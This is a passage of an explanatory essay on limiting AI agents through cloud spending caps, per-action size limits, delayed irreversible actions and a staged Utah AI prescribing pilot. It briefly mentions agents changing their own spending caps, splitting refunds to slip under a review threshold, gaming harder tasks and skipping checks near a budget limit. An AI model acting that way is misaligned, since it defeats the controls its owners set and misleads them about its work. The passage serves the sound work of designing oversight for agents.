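According to Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, Google's caps on AI services take effect within minutes rather than instantly. They work this quickly because they use estimates based on list prices instead of waiting for the final bill. But the accounting agent that retried a corrupted record spent more than $800 a minute, so a five-minute delay would have cost its owner over $4,000. Google charges customers for any spending above the cap and recommends setting it slightly below the true limit.

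Warnings can help if spending rises slowly. Google sends emails at 50%, 80% and 100% of the cap. AWS sends them at 50%, 75% and 90%, and when spending is on course to reach the cap within ten days. But with a $1,000 cap, an email at 80% would have given the accounting agent's owner about 14 seconds to react.

A hard cap can become a soft budget constraint if it is too easy to lift. Google's customers can lift theirs with one click, and it then doesn't trigger again that month unless they also raise the amount. Someone who lifts the cap on the third of the month to finish one job could leave the service uncapped for the next four weeks. Vercel's customers have to be more deliberate, because raising the limit doesn't restart their projects and they have to resume each one separately.

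An agent with its owner's full access to the account might also be able to change its own cap. Google Cloud has a separate permission for configuring spending caps, which an owner can withhold from the agent.

Google's caps also can't limit a company's total spending, because each applies to one service in one project. A company with five projects that each use four services would need 20 caps. At $500 each, they would allow $10,000 a month. OpenAI's limits are more flexible because customers can set them for a whole organisation, a project or a single access key, according to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*.

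A limit can start to work differently without being renamed. In 2024, Willison welcomed a monthly project cap that rejected requests over the limit (*OpenAI*). A reply in the OpenAI forum thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project* quotes later wording under which requests continued and the budget only triggered alerts. OpenAI now offers both alerts and hard limits. Owners should therefore test what happens at a limit, and retest periodically.

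### A staged release in medicine

Utah is testing an AI system that prescribes acne treatments, with less supervision by doctors at each stage. The company Nolla Health is running the pilot for a year from October 2026, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, doctors review a sample each week.

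Throughout the pilot, the system can also prescribe only preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin. It doesn't treat severe acne or prescribe pills. Patients pay from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*), so a cap on spending would do little to limit medical harm. The treatment restrictions keep the likely harm from one mistake low, which makes it reasonable to let the system act before a doctor has checked its decision.

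The first stage alone can't show that serious errors are rare. If each patient gets one prescription, 100 prescriptions without a serious error would show with 95% confidence only that the serious error rate is below 3%. Another 500 without one would lower that bound to 0.5%. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, up to 20 of the 500 patients in the second stage might receive a prescription that a doctor would not have chosen. Most of these would presumably be differences of judgement rather than dangerous mistakes, and the daily review should find them quickly.

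Under the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla Health may provide only the services in its approved proposal, and every party, including the AI office and the state's licensing division, must sign any change. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the office can't approve a pilot without the agency that regulates the profession. These requirements make the limit on the system's role much harder to loosen under commercial pressure than a cloud spending cap.

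The agreement also forbids the company from using its terms of service to avoid legal liability for harm the system causes, which gives the company a reason to be careful.

An earlier Utah pilot had longer review stages but covered far more treatments. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that a system from the company Doctronic could renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Doctors would review its decisions for the first 250 patients immediately and for the next 1,000 afterwards. If each patient renewed one drug and demand were spread evenly, doctors would review only six or seven renewals per drug. A large number of reviewed cases can therefore provide little evidence about any one permission.

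In April 2026, about three months after the Doctronic pilot began, Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending it, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state later approved more prescribing pilots. A staged plan doesn't settle who should judge whether the evidence is good enough, and the company, the AI office and the medical board may see the risks differently.

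In an interview with ASCO AI in Oncology, law professor Sara Gerke points out that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and questions whether Nolla Health's system needs approval as a medical device.

### What to limit

Different limits affect different parts of the loss formula, *N* · *e* · *s* (actions, error rate and severity).

| Limit | Main effect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
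| Total spending | Lowers *N*, and limits the money the agent can lose | Damage from cheap actions |
| Actions per minute | Lowers *N* before someone notices a problem | Slow damage that nobody notices |
| Number of copies | Lowers *N* across the company | What each copy can do |
| Size of one action | Lowers *s* | Many small errors |
| Irreversible actions | Lowers *s* by keeping errors repairable | Harm before the repair |

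OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* notes that limits on speed and limits on spending are separate controls. An agent can spend too much in a month without exceeding its per-minute limit, or use up its whole monthly budget in one night.

None of these limits makes an agent more accurate. A person who approves actions can lower the effective error rate by rejecting bad ones, but they only have time to check some actions, so it makes sense to check the ones where a mistake would do the most harm.

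Suppose an agent issues 1,000 refunds a day, 980 of $20 and 20 of $1,000, and each has a 2% chance of being wrong. The expected loss is $392 a day from the small refunds and $400 from the large ones. Halving the number of refunds would halve the loss but leave half the customers waiting. If a person instead checked every refund over $100 and caught all the errors, the loss would also fall by about half, and the agent would still handle 98% of the refunds alone.

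This agent could get around the size limit by splitting a $1,000 refund into ten of $100, perhaps without intending to avoid the check. A daily limit on the total refunded to each customer would prevent that. Size limits should also cover other actions that can cause damage, such as deleting records or emailing many people at once.

Owners can sometimes make an irreversible action reversible by delaying it. An email system might hold an agent's messages for ten minutes, or a database might keep deleted records for 30 days. The agent can keep working, and someone has time to undo a mistake. Where a delay isn't possible, removing the tool is safer than telling the agent not to use it, because such instructions had only a limited effect in Yang and colleagues' tests.

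### What caps cost

A cap on each task stops the longest tasks first, and these may be the most valuable. Suppose an agent has ten tasks. Nine cost $10 each and produce $50 of value each, while the tenth costs $200 and produces $1,000. With no cap, the owner spends $290 and gets $1,450 of value. A cap of $50 per task stops the tenth task before it finishes. The owner then spends $140, including $50 wasted on the tenth task, and gets $450 of value, so the cap saves $150 but loses $1,000 of output.

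The owner usually can't tell in advance whether a long run reflects a valuable task or an agent in trouble. A review partway through can help if the agent has by then produced something a person or program can check, such as a working part of a software project. If there is nothing to check until the end, the owner must accept either more waste from failed runs or fewer long tasks.

Stopping an agent can also leave work half done. Google Cloud lets requests already under way finish after a cap takes effect, but an agent's task may take hundreds of requests, so the task may still not finish. The owner can reserve part of the budget for stopping safely. If a task has a $100 budget, for example, the software running the agent could stop it from starting new work at $90 and use the remaining $10 to save its progress or undo incomplete changes. Before starting a group of changes that must all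 happen together, the software should check that enough money remains to finish them.

Pausing an agent may not stop all charges. Google still charges for storage and other resources that remain after a cap takes effect. AWS sets a minimum spending limit based on likely use and the previous month's activity, so an owner may have to shut down some resources before choosing a lower limit.

An agent that can see its remaining budget may also behave differently. Seeing the budget helped agents use their searches better in the web-research experiment described earlier. But an agent close to its limit might skip a final check or take a shortcut to finish within budget. Tighter limits may be one reason that agents gamed Thaman's harder tasks more often. An owner could test this by giving copies of an agent the same tasks and the same real budget, but showing some copies a smaller remaining balance.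 The owner could then compare how often each group makes mistakes.
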